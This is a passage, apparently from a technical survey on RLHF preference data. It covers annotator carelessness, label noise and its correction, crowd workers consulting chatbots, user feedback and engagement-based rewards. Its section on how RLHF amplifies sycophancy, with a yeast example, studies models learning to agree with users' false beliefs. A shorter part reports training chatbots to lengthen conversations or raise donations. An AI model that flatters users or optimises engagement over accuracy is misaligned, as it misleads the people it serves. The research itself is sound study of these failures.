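With 100 repeated items, chance alone makes the match rate vary by about 3.5 percentage points (one standard error). Dividing by (1 − δ)/2 = 0.45 gives a standard error of about 0.08 in η, so the estimate would typically fall between 0.72 and 0.88. For an annotator with 1,000 items to label, 100 repeats add 10% to the work.

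The table applies both formulas to an annotator with η = 0.8. The audit examples assume that the annotator and the expert each choose the more popular reply with the same probability.

| Method | Expected match if η = 1 | Expected match if η = 0.8 | Error in η with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, 60:40 pairs | 52% | 51.6% | 2.50 |
| Expert audit, 90:10 pairs | 82% | 75.6% | 0.13 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 0.08 |
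| Repeats, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | 0.27 |

Auditing 100 close calls is useless, because it gives an error of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even on clear pairs, an expert would have to check about 300 items to match the precision of 100 repeats with δ = 0.1.

The advantage depends on δ, which can't be estimated from the repeats alone. A match rate of 86% means η = 0.72 if careful people never waver (δ = 0), but η = 0.9 if δ is 0.2. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small and use 0.02 in some of their simulations. The last row of the table shows a much less favourable case, the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, in which ten people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If all of them had been fully attentive, δ would be 0.64.

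Whether repeats work better than audits depends on why a pair is a close call. If 60% of people firmly prefer reply A and 40% firmly prefer reply B, comparing an annotator's label with an expert's reveals little about that annotator, but each annotator will give the same answer twice. If every individual is torn between A and B, repeats are no better than audits. A project can roughly estimate δ by asking a few people it knows to be careful, such as its own researchers, to label the same items twice.

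The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careful the first time is careful the second time. If attention instead varies independently between the two times, η² replaces η, and the example annotator would match only 78.8% of the time. The original formula would then give an η of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.8.

Repeats also can't detect a consistent bad habit. An annotator who always picks the longer reply will give the same answer every time and appear fully attentive. Swapping the positions of the two replies exposes people who always click the left one, but not those who go by length. Annotators may also remember their first answer, especially if the repeat comes soon. Expert audits measure random carelessness less precisely, but they can catch the habit of picking the longer reply.

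### Time logs

Most annotation software can record how long each judgement takes. A careful judgement takes at least as long as reading both replies, and nobody can read two 500-word replies in five seconds. A long time is harder to interpret, because the annotator may have been thinking hard or taking a break.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* considers whether one of its seven student annotators worked too fast. This student's median time was 108 seconds per pair of stories, while the slowest student's was 418. The two stories in a pair averaged about 1,070 words in total, so reading them in 108 seconds would require nearly 600 words a minute, more than twice the usual speed of silent reading, and would leave no time for the six questions.

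The researchers kept the student's answers because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace throughout, and because leaving the answers out hardly changed the results. Without them, the share of choices in favour of one type of model moved by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question. Leaving out some of the slower students moved it by up to 4.1 points.

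The second check shows that the study's conclusions didn't depend on the fast student, but not that the student read carefully. In their overall preferences, the seven students chose the reasoning models 55.2% of the time. If one of them had flipped coins, leaving that student out would have moved the figure by only about 0.9 percentage points. When opinion is almost evenly split, random answers barely affect the average, so this test can't detect them. Repeating some pairs would have been more informative, but no student read the same story twice.

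Steady timing doesn't rule out tiredness. In a survey after the task, three of the seven students reported fatigue. One said it would have changed their answers, and the other two said it might have.

### What pay can do

A project that can estimate attentiveness can also pay annotators for it. Liu and colleagues model a company that offers a contract and an annotator who then decides how carefully to work. Careful work takes effort, and the company can't observe the annotator's attentiveness η directly, only the results on n monitored items, such as repeats.

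Two simple contracts tie an annotator's pay to giving matching answers when items are repeated. A bonus contract pays a base wage plus a fixed sum if enough of the answers match. A linear contract raises pay by the same amount for each match.

Pay depends partly on luck under both linear and bonus contracts, because even a careful annotator sometimes gives a different answer the second time. People who dislike risk want extra pay to accept it, which makes careful work more expensive for the company. An unlucky answer costs the annotator little under a linear contract, and luck averages out over many items, but under a bonus contract one unlucky answer near the threshold can cost the annotator the whole bonus.

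The paper measures how much worse off the company is than if it could see η directly. As the number of monitored items, n, grows, this shortfall falls in proportion to 1/n under the best linear contract, and no contract can improve on that rate. Under the best bonus contract, it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 to 400 monitored items cuts the linear contract's shortfall to 25% of what it was and the bonus contract's to about 44%.

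The result depends on how annotators choose their effort. If they can only pick from a few fixed levels, such as careful or careless, the company only has to tell those levels apart, and Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that bonuses then work extremely well. If annotators don't mind risk, a linear contract achieves the ideal outcome with any number of monitored items. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how real annotators would respond.

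A more practical danger of paying for matching answers is that the easiest way to earn full pay is to follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer reply. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that careless answers are random. A project that pays for consistency should therefore also audit some labels or include attention checks in which the longer reply is clearly wrong.

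### Annotators who pass the work to an AI

An annotator who asks a chatbot which reply is better can defeat most of these methods. The chatbot will easily tell the science essay from the cruise and the recipe, will probably answer repeated questions similarly, and can write a fluent reason. If several annotators use the same chatbot, their agreement may rise. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that AI use can make workers' output more alike, so unusually high agreement on close calls can be a warning sign.

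Estimates of how many crowd workers use language models vary widely and mostly concern written answers, not preference labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. It also cites a later study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, said they had used one for open-ended questions.

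The rate of AI-assisted answers differs greatly between platforms. In surveys of 250 people in total, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found such answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's MTurk. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) suggests the problem is less common, but reports that such submissions are routinely approved.

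Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. In nine cases, workers had said they used AI. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

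Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 41 had expected it, and 31 of those had taken precautions. About two-thirds of the 31 warned workers against using AI, and a third disabled copying and pasting. Warnings are easy to add, but they may give some workers the idea of using AI. When researchers suspected AI use, 25 of the 44 excluded the answers and six kept them without special treatment. No reliable test for AI-written text exists, so a careful person with a bland style can have their answers excluded and lose their pay.

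Some current safeguards block or detect agents, which are AI programs that operate a web browser and complete the whole task on their own. Agents seem to be rare so far. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) had a US and a British sample of about 1,800 participants each, and Prolific's authenticity check flagged nobody in the US sample and two people in the British one. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test of a video-based attention check that 98% of Prolific participants passed, compared with 17% of AI agents.

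These tools don't stop a real person from consulting a chatbot. For their study of distress, Aquilina and colleagues banned AI use, blocked known browser agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied text from an item. They excluded people flagged during the practice round and dropped individual labels flagged later. The screening stage flagged 38% of those who started the study. Those people were not necessarily using AI, because people also copy text to look up a word or translate a phrase. The researchers accept that no procedure can fully rule out AI use.

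Another option is to disable copying altogether, as *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) did in an experiment with an economic game. The paper notes that chatbot use on a second device is much harder to detect. An annotator can photograph two replies with a phone, ask a chatbot which is better, and click on its choice without leaving any trace of the chatbot in the annotation software.

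Xu and Malkin found that their countermeasures against AI use reduced it but did not necessarily improve the data. People who would have used a chatbot may put little effort into their own answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can show whether someone typed an answer or pasted it in. For preference labels, this works only if annotators also write reasons, since clicking on the better reply involves no typing. Even then, an annotator can read a chatbot's reason off a phone and type it in.

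## What do careless or biased labels do to the trained model?

Checks on annotators catch some bad labels, and the rest end up in the training data. Systematic errors in these labels are more harmful than random ones because they don't cancel out over many comparisons. Random errors largely do, though they make each comparison less informative.

### What is left of a careless comparison

Take a pair on which all careful annotators would agree, such as bread replies A and D. An annotator with attentiveness η gets it wrong with probability ε = (1 − η)/2, because half of the careless answers are right by chance. Instead of a full bit, the label carries

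1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits.

| Attentiveness η | Correct labels | Bits left | Largest score lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.4 |

The information in an annotator's labels falls much faster than the annotator's attentiveness, η. An annotator with η = 0.5 still gets three in four labels right, but would have to work almost three times as fast as one with η = 0.8 to provide the same information in the same time.

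If three annotators with η = 0.8 labeled the same pair, their majority label would be right 97% of the time and carry 0.82 bits of information. Three labels on three different pairs would carry 1.59 bits in total, so if the errors are random, the money is better spent on new pairs.

Random errors shrink the gaps between replies' scores but, given enough data, leave the scores in the right order. If every annotator skims a fifth of the items and chooses at random on those, no reply can win more than 90% of its comparisons, however much better it is. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives it a lead of at most log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points.

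Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, calculate how many comparisons are needed when some labels are wrong. They treat the model's internal representations of the examples as two clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes even when the share of flipped labels, ε, is fairly close to half. If the clusters overlap, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. This equals 1/η², where η is attentiveness, so halving attentiveness requires at least four times as many comparisons.

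One study tested its theory of label errors by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two AI behaviours and flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy held up at higher error rates for the behaviour whose two clusters of statements were further apart. A smaller model, which separated the clusters less well, was more sensitive to errors. The task was much simpler than judging dialogue, because the theory treats replies as single tokens and the tests measured whether a model could pick the right answer, not write one.

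### Training on deliberately wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect on written replies. They used T5-Large, a model with only 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer requests for help. For each prompt, the model generated eight replies, which they grouped into four pairs. A larger reward model supplied the "correct" label for each pair, and the researchers then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

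- flipping labels completely at random
- choosing the better reply with a Bradley–Terry probability, so that mistakes were more common on close calls
- adding random errors to the two scores before comparing them

They trained the model with DPO and measured its win rate, which is how often the same large reward model preferred its replies to those of the SFT model. Up to an error rate of about 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong (η = 0.1), but it made the model worse when the labels were random.

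The three kinds of error did about equal damage when they were equally frequent. None of them favoured a particular feature of the replies, so the experiment doesn't test a habit such as preferring longer replies.

Keeping the trained model closer to the SFT model did not reduce the damage. Removing pairs with similar scores helped against the two kinds of error that are more common on close pairs, even when it discarded over half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. The filter used the reward model that defined the correct answers, which a real project wouldn't have.

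### Correcting for random errors

If a project knows the error rate, it can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a method called robust DPO:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

L is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second term is the loss with the label reversed. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and the model scores reply A at 2 and reply D at −1. The ordinary loss is 0.049 if the label correctly favours A and 3.049 if it wrongly favours D. The corrected losses are −0.326 and 3.424. Over nine correct labels and one wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.049, the same as the ordinary loss when every label is correct.

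The correction works only on average. A single wrong label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would without the correction, and dividing by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate, makes this worse as ε rises. The project also has to know ε, and the guide suggests a range of 5% to 20%. Gao and colleagues found that 20% to 40% of labels disagree with experts or another reference, but some of that disagreement may be a real difference of opinion.

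Other methods estimate how reliable each pair is. Some reduce the weight of suspicious pairs, and others limit the influence of outliers or filter repeatedly during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most of them treat a pair as either correct or flipped, although some pairs contain no information about preference. *PORT* (2026) objects that filters discard a whole pair even when only a few tokens are at fault, so it adjusts the weights of individual tokens instead.

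### Removing suspicious pairs

The largest comparison of cleaning methods is *Clean First, Align Later*, by Yeh and Li (2025). They applied 13 methods to four public datasets, trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data with SFT and DPO, and scored its replies with a separate reward model. Some methods removed suspicious pairs, and others reversed their labels. The table shows the average scores for five methods.

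| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
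| Smallest score lead: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

Removing pairs beat reversing them in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Removing pairs by majority vote of six reward models was the only method that improved the score on every dataset. On UltraFeedback, only three of the 13 methods did better than no cleaning.

To see why reversing the labels worked badly, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the reward models had rejected. In many, the prompt was a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, so neither order of the replies was useful training data. Some of the rejected pairs had correct labels, which reversing made wrong.

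These results may overstate how well the voting method works, because a reward model measured the improvement and reward models can share the same biases. If all six models give confident replies higher scores, they will reject the labels of annotators who noticed that a confident reply was wrong.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Suppose 70% of careful annotators would prefer a short, correct reply to a longer one with a mistake, but in 30% of comparisons the annotator doesn't read the replies. If these annotators flip a coin, the short reply still wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64% of comparisons. If they always pick the longer reply, the short one wins only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the reward model learns that the longer reply is better.

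Collecting more labels on such pairs makes the wrong answer more certain. Chance might still put the short reply ahead with 100 labels, but the longer one is almost certain to win with a million. If a share p of careful people prefer the short reply, the bias reverses the order once more than 1 − 1/(2p) of judgements follow the length rule. This threshold is 44% for p = 0.9 but only 17% for p = 0.6, so close calls are the easiest to reverse.

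An annotator's consistent bias is harmful when it depends on the text of the replies, but some other consistent biases are harmless. For example, an annotator may click the left reply too often, but a reward model scores each reply separately, and its position on the screen is not part of the model's input. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for scores of this kind, errors that favour one position are equivalent to errors that favour neither.

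Methods designed for random errors may also reduce some biases. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested one on labels that the researchers had flipped to favor shorter replies. The method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ordering is fragile, was more accurate on new pairs than other noise-tolerant methods. But the test used the original labels as the correct answers. When annotators share a bias, the labels used for testing usually contain it too.

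### Confidence and length

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers assess replies from several language models. One group scored each reply from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, while another checked for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source text did.

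In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure. They also checked 300 replies themselves for each kind of error. Crowd workers missed some of the factual errors the researchers found, and missed more when the reply sounded confident. Overall scores also correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive other workers thought the reply was, though good replies may simply sound more assertive.

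These workers were not especially careless. The first experiment included replies written for a different prompt as an attention check, and workers scored them below the matching reply more than 97% of the time. But the researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgements were an imperfect standard.

The evidence on length from hired annotators is less direct. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study attributed this preference to a wordy, chatty style, but the effects of wordiness and friendliness are hard to separate. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models undervalued improvements that shortened a summary, which shows that a preference for length can also arise or grow in the reward model.

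Training on people's preferences may make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than models from the AI company Cohere trained without reinforcement learning, even at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### Agreement with the user, and how training enlarges it

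People also reward replies that agree with them, which makes models sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2023 study of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues. They found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Their own paper explains how such a slight bias can become a strong one. Suppose a user writes, "I read that boiling water wakes yeast, so I'm about to knead in a cup of it." The SFT model agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the mistake in 70%. If annotators prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives agreeing replies a reward that is log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher. RLHF then multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength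 of the KL penalty.

| KL penalty β | Agreement is multiplied, relative to correction, by | Share of agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

These figures assume that training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, which real training only approximates. If annotators instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the share of agreeing replies would fall from 30% to about 5% with β = 0.1. A model that is already accurate on the facts is less affected. If it initially agreed only 1% of the time, a 55% preference for agreement would raise this to 7%.

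Shapira and colleagues prove that whether light training makes a model agree more or less depends on how much higher, on average, the reward model scores agreeing replies than correcting ones. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this average difference has the same sign as the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing reply. Strong preferences therefore count for more than slight ones. If people choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time on nine pairs but only 5% of the time on a tenth, the average log-odds are negative, and the reward model favours correction overall. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any score, so neither more data nor a larger reward model would remove the bias.

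The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

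The experiment doesn't show that annotators caused the bias, because the team did not examine the data behind each reward model. It also used replies from a model instructed to agree or to correct. In most cases, the reward models did favour the truth.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the bread example, a penalty of 0.2 points would exactly cancel the agreeing reply's lead. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when a reply only hints at it. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty.

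They also suggest, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer replies that share it. The same person did both in Anthropic's early conversations and in the Community Alignment dataset. Having a second person judge some of the replies would be a simple test.

### Is there a preference behind the label?

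Both kinds of error are possible only when the annotator has a preference, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't have one. They draw on about sixty years of survey research, which found that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person's answers can look almost random when the question is repeated months later.

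They looked for this in the PRISM training data, in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted these conflicts into four types.

| Type of response | Conflicts | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Remove or give less weight |
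| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the reply or the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, perhaps not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

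The researchers looked only at cases where the scores differed, so the 57% is a share of those conflicts, not of all labels. They sorted the cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that rule. Someone who slid the marker carelessly would produce the same scores. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but such checks miss many people who skim.

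Their second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of requests that they considered to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

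The rate varied from 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor pair. Some of this may be a sensible reaction to the wording. The average ratings of the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, so annotators as a group saw the first as more dangerous. In four other pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly worse, but annotators rated the other as worse by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

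### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how much inconsistent annotators affect the combined verdict. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so they compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of their ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the ratings.

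Annotators with below-average ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful than the others did. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. An appendix lists 17 changed verdicts with only the more consistent half of annotators and 11 with only the less consistent half, without an explanation of how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Someone who separates mild requests about self-harm from serious ones will have ratings that vary a lot within the theme, while someone who gives every such request a 90 will look perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore have removed people who make finer distinctions or who are more permissive. The change in verdicts shows only that the two groups differ, not which is right.

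All of this evidence comes from scores, and people may be more consistent when they compare replies. A person who scores a reply 60 one day and 85 the next might prefer it to the same alternative both times. But the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that comparisons can be inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

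### Disagreement as error or as a difference in values

Filtering can also remove annotators whose views are unusual but real. *The Consensus Trap*, by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), reviews 346 papers on data annotation and argues that researchers too often treat disagreement as noise. People's identities and experiences affect what they notice. In one study it cites, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. In another, men's ratings of how safe a street looked did not reflect the risks that women saw.

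The review adds that paid annotators may hide such differences. Someone who fears losing income for disagreeing with the majority has a reason to guess the expected answer. High agreement can therefore result from the payment rules as much as from shared values.

Labels alone don't show whether an annotator was careless or disagreed, so a correction for random errors can remove real objections. If replies containing a certain joke win 90% of their comparisons, robust DPO with ε = 0.1 treats the joke as unanimously liked, even if every annotator read carefully and a tenth of them found it insulting.

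Ghafouri and colleagues agree that real differences in values should be kept, so they check whether annotators are consistent with themselves rather than with each other. An annotator who objects to the joke both times has a stable view, even if nobody else shares it, while one who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 probably doesn't. In their data, age, race, income, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that removing inconsistent annotators would not single out any group defined by these traits. However, the same filter did remove the more permissive annotators.

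Repeating comparisons to check annotators' consistency also has limits. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both will answer consistently even though they are judging different things. Clearer instructions would help here, whereas a model that tried to represent both "values" would be fitting a misunderstanding. Someone torn between two values they care about may also waver more than someone who doesn't care, which is a reason to give inconsistent labels less weight instead of removing the annotator.

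Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. A project could then train one reward model on all the labels and another that gives unstable labels less weight, and test both on new comparisons made by people whose answers are stable.

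## Can users' choices or AI judges replace hired annotators?

Hired annotators judge answers to questions that other people asked, which may be one reason some of their labels reflect no real preference. Users have more reason to care which reply is better because they asked the question themselves. They also ask about subjects that no team of annotators could cover, and they give feedback without pay. Developers already use both user feedback and AI judges, which can label any number of replies at low cost.

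### What users' feedback measures

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes ChatGPT's comparison mode, in which a user occasionally sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Users can also give a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The service can also record their behaviour, such as whether they keep chatting, ask for a new version of a reply or come back the next day.

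| Signal | Who supplies it | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | Users who see a pair and click | Which reply the user prefers | A hurried user clicks either reply to get on with baking |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Users who choose to react | Whether one reply pleased or annoyed the user | Reply D gets a thumbs-up before the dough fails |
| Behaviour | Every user | Whether the user stayed, retried or returned | Reply A solves the problem, so the user leaves |

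When users choose between two replies, they make the same judgement as hired annotators, so their choices fit the Bradley–Terry loss directly. A thumbs-up rates one reply without comparing it to another, and users' behaviour isn't a judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at all three when it tries a new model on a small number of users.

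Users know best what they wanted, but they don't always know whether an answer is right. Someone who asks about dough because they know little about yeast can't easily spot the mistake in reply D.

### Finding the careful users

Nobody pays users to be careful, and a platform cannot easily give them attention checks or repeated comparisons. Cai and Li propose estimating each user's attentiveness, η, by controlling which models write the two replies the user compares.

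One reply comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which careful people prefer the stronger model's reply. A user who judges a share η of the pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest picks the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

| | μ = 0.98 | μ = 0.74 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks of the stronger model if η = 1 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
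| Picks of the stronger model if η = 0.5 | 74% | 62% | 50% |
| Picks of the stronger model if η = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Typical error in η after 50 choices, if η = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.29 | No estimate possible |

The expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates η for all users together. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It then calculates how likely each value of η is for each user, given that user's choices, and uses the results to improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The platform then trains only on the choices of users who seem attentive. Cai and Li prove that the estimated distribution of attentiveness approaches the true one as the numbers of users and choices grow, provided that μ is known and the same for everyone.

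Without μ, users' choices don't show how attentive they are. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ = 0.6, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) if μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest that experts label a few tens of pairs to measure μ. With 30 pairs, an estimate of μ = 0.74 would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the estimates of η would be rough. Ranking the users is easier, because if they have all judged the same number of pairs, the least attentive are those who picked the stronger model least often.

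To test the method, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each judged 50 pairs of replies from two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. They used a reward model to make the careful choices and a coin flip to make the careless ones. They then ran DPO on a 7B Qwen model, using either all the labels or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the model before DPO.

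| Prompts | Simulated users | All labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% careful (η = 0.98), 20% careless (η = 0.2) | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | η varies around an average of 0.75 | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% careful, 20% careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | η varies around an average of 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four settings, even though it discarded a fifth of the labels. Selecting users by their true attentiveness, which a real platform can't know, would have raised the 64% in the second row to 67%.

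A wide gap between the two models makes careless users easier to spot, but it also produces very weak rejected replies, which Cai and Li expect to harm DPO. They consider a moderate gap best, but their results don't show this, since filtering gave a 64% win rate with both μ = 0.98 and μ = 0.74.

The simulation makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Every simulated user either judged like the same reward model or guessed, so preferring the weaker model's replies could only mean carelessness. A real user who likes short answers might often pick a weaker model's terse replies, and the filter would discard that user's choices. It could wrongly treat a user who always clicks the longer reply as very attentive if the stronger model usually writes longer replies, as in one of the pairs Curci and colleagues examined. A platform would also have to show its users replies from a model it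 knows to be worse.

### Training for engagement

Behaviour provides far more data than clicks, because every conversation leaves a record. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used these records from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters.

They labelled single replies by simple rules. One rule counted a reply as good if the user kept chatting after it, and another counted it as good unless the user asked for a new version. They trained small reward models to predict these labels. The chatbot stayed the same but wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Over 30 days, they compared groups of new users who had different reward models with a group that had none.

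| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Making conversations longer and getting users to return are different goals. The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. Similarly, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that users who had the longest sessions with the chatbot Zo returned less often, though this is only a correlation.

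Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and about 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points, while one that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%. The second model did better even though each of its labels carried about a fifth as many bits, so the rare one-star ratings were more useful than their information content suggests.

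Users' behaviour depends on more than what the replies say. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. Their measurements also don't show whether the replies were accurate or good for the users. Longer chats may be a reasonable goal for an entertainment app, but someone who gets reply A to the bread question can stop chatting and save the dough, so a rule based on conversation length would label the best reply a failure.

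Developers can instead train for the outcome of a conversation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for emotional support and persuasion dialogues in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*. An emotional support conversation succeeded if the user had expressed all their negative thoughts and feelings by the end. For persuasion, the researchers measured how much the user agreed to give to charity, up to $2.

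Their preference pairs came from simulated conversations. At each turn, the dialogue model proposed three replies, and another language model played the user. A tree search continued the most promising conversations until they ended. Replies that led to success more often received higher values. The team paired higher-valued with lower-valued replies to the same message and trained the dialogue model on these pairs with DPO.

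In 128 new conversations with simulated users, the success rate in emotional support rose from 64% to 80%. The average donation in the persuasion task rose from $0.58 to $1.29. Conversation length barely changed. But the training signal came from the same kind of simulated user, so the model may partly have learned what works on the simulation. The tests with real people were very small. Five participants used the emotional-support models for a week, and over 19 conversations they rated the new model 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness and the old one 7.0.

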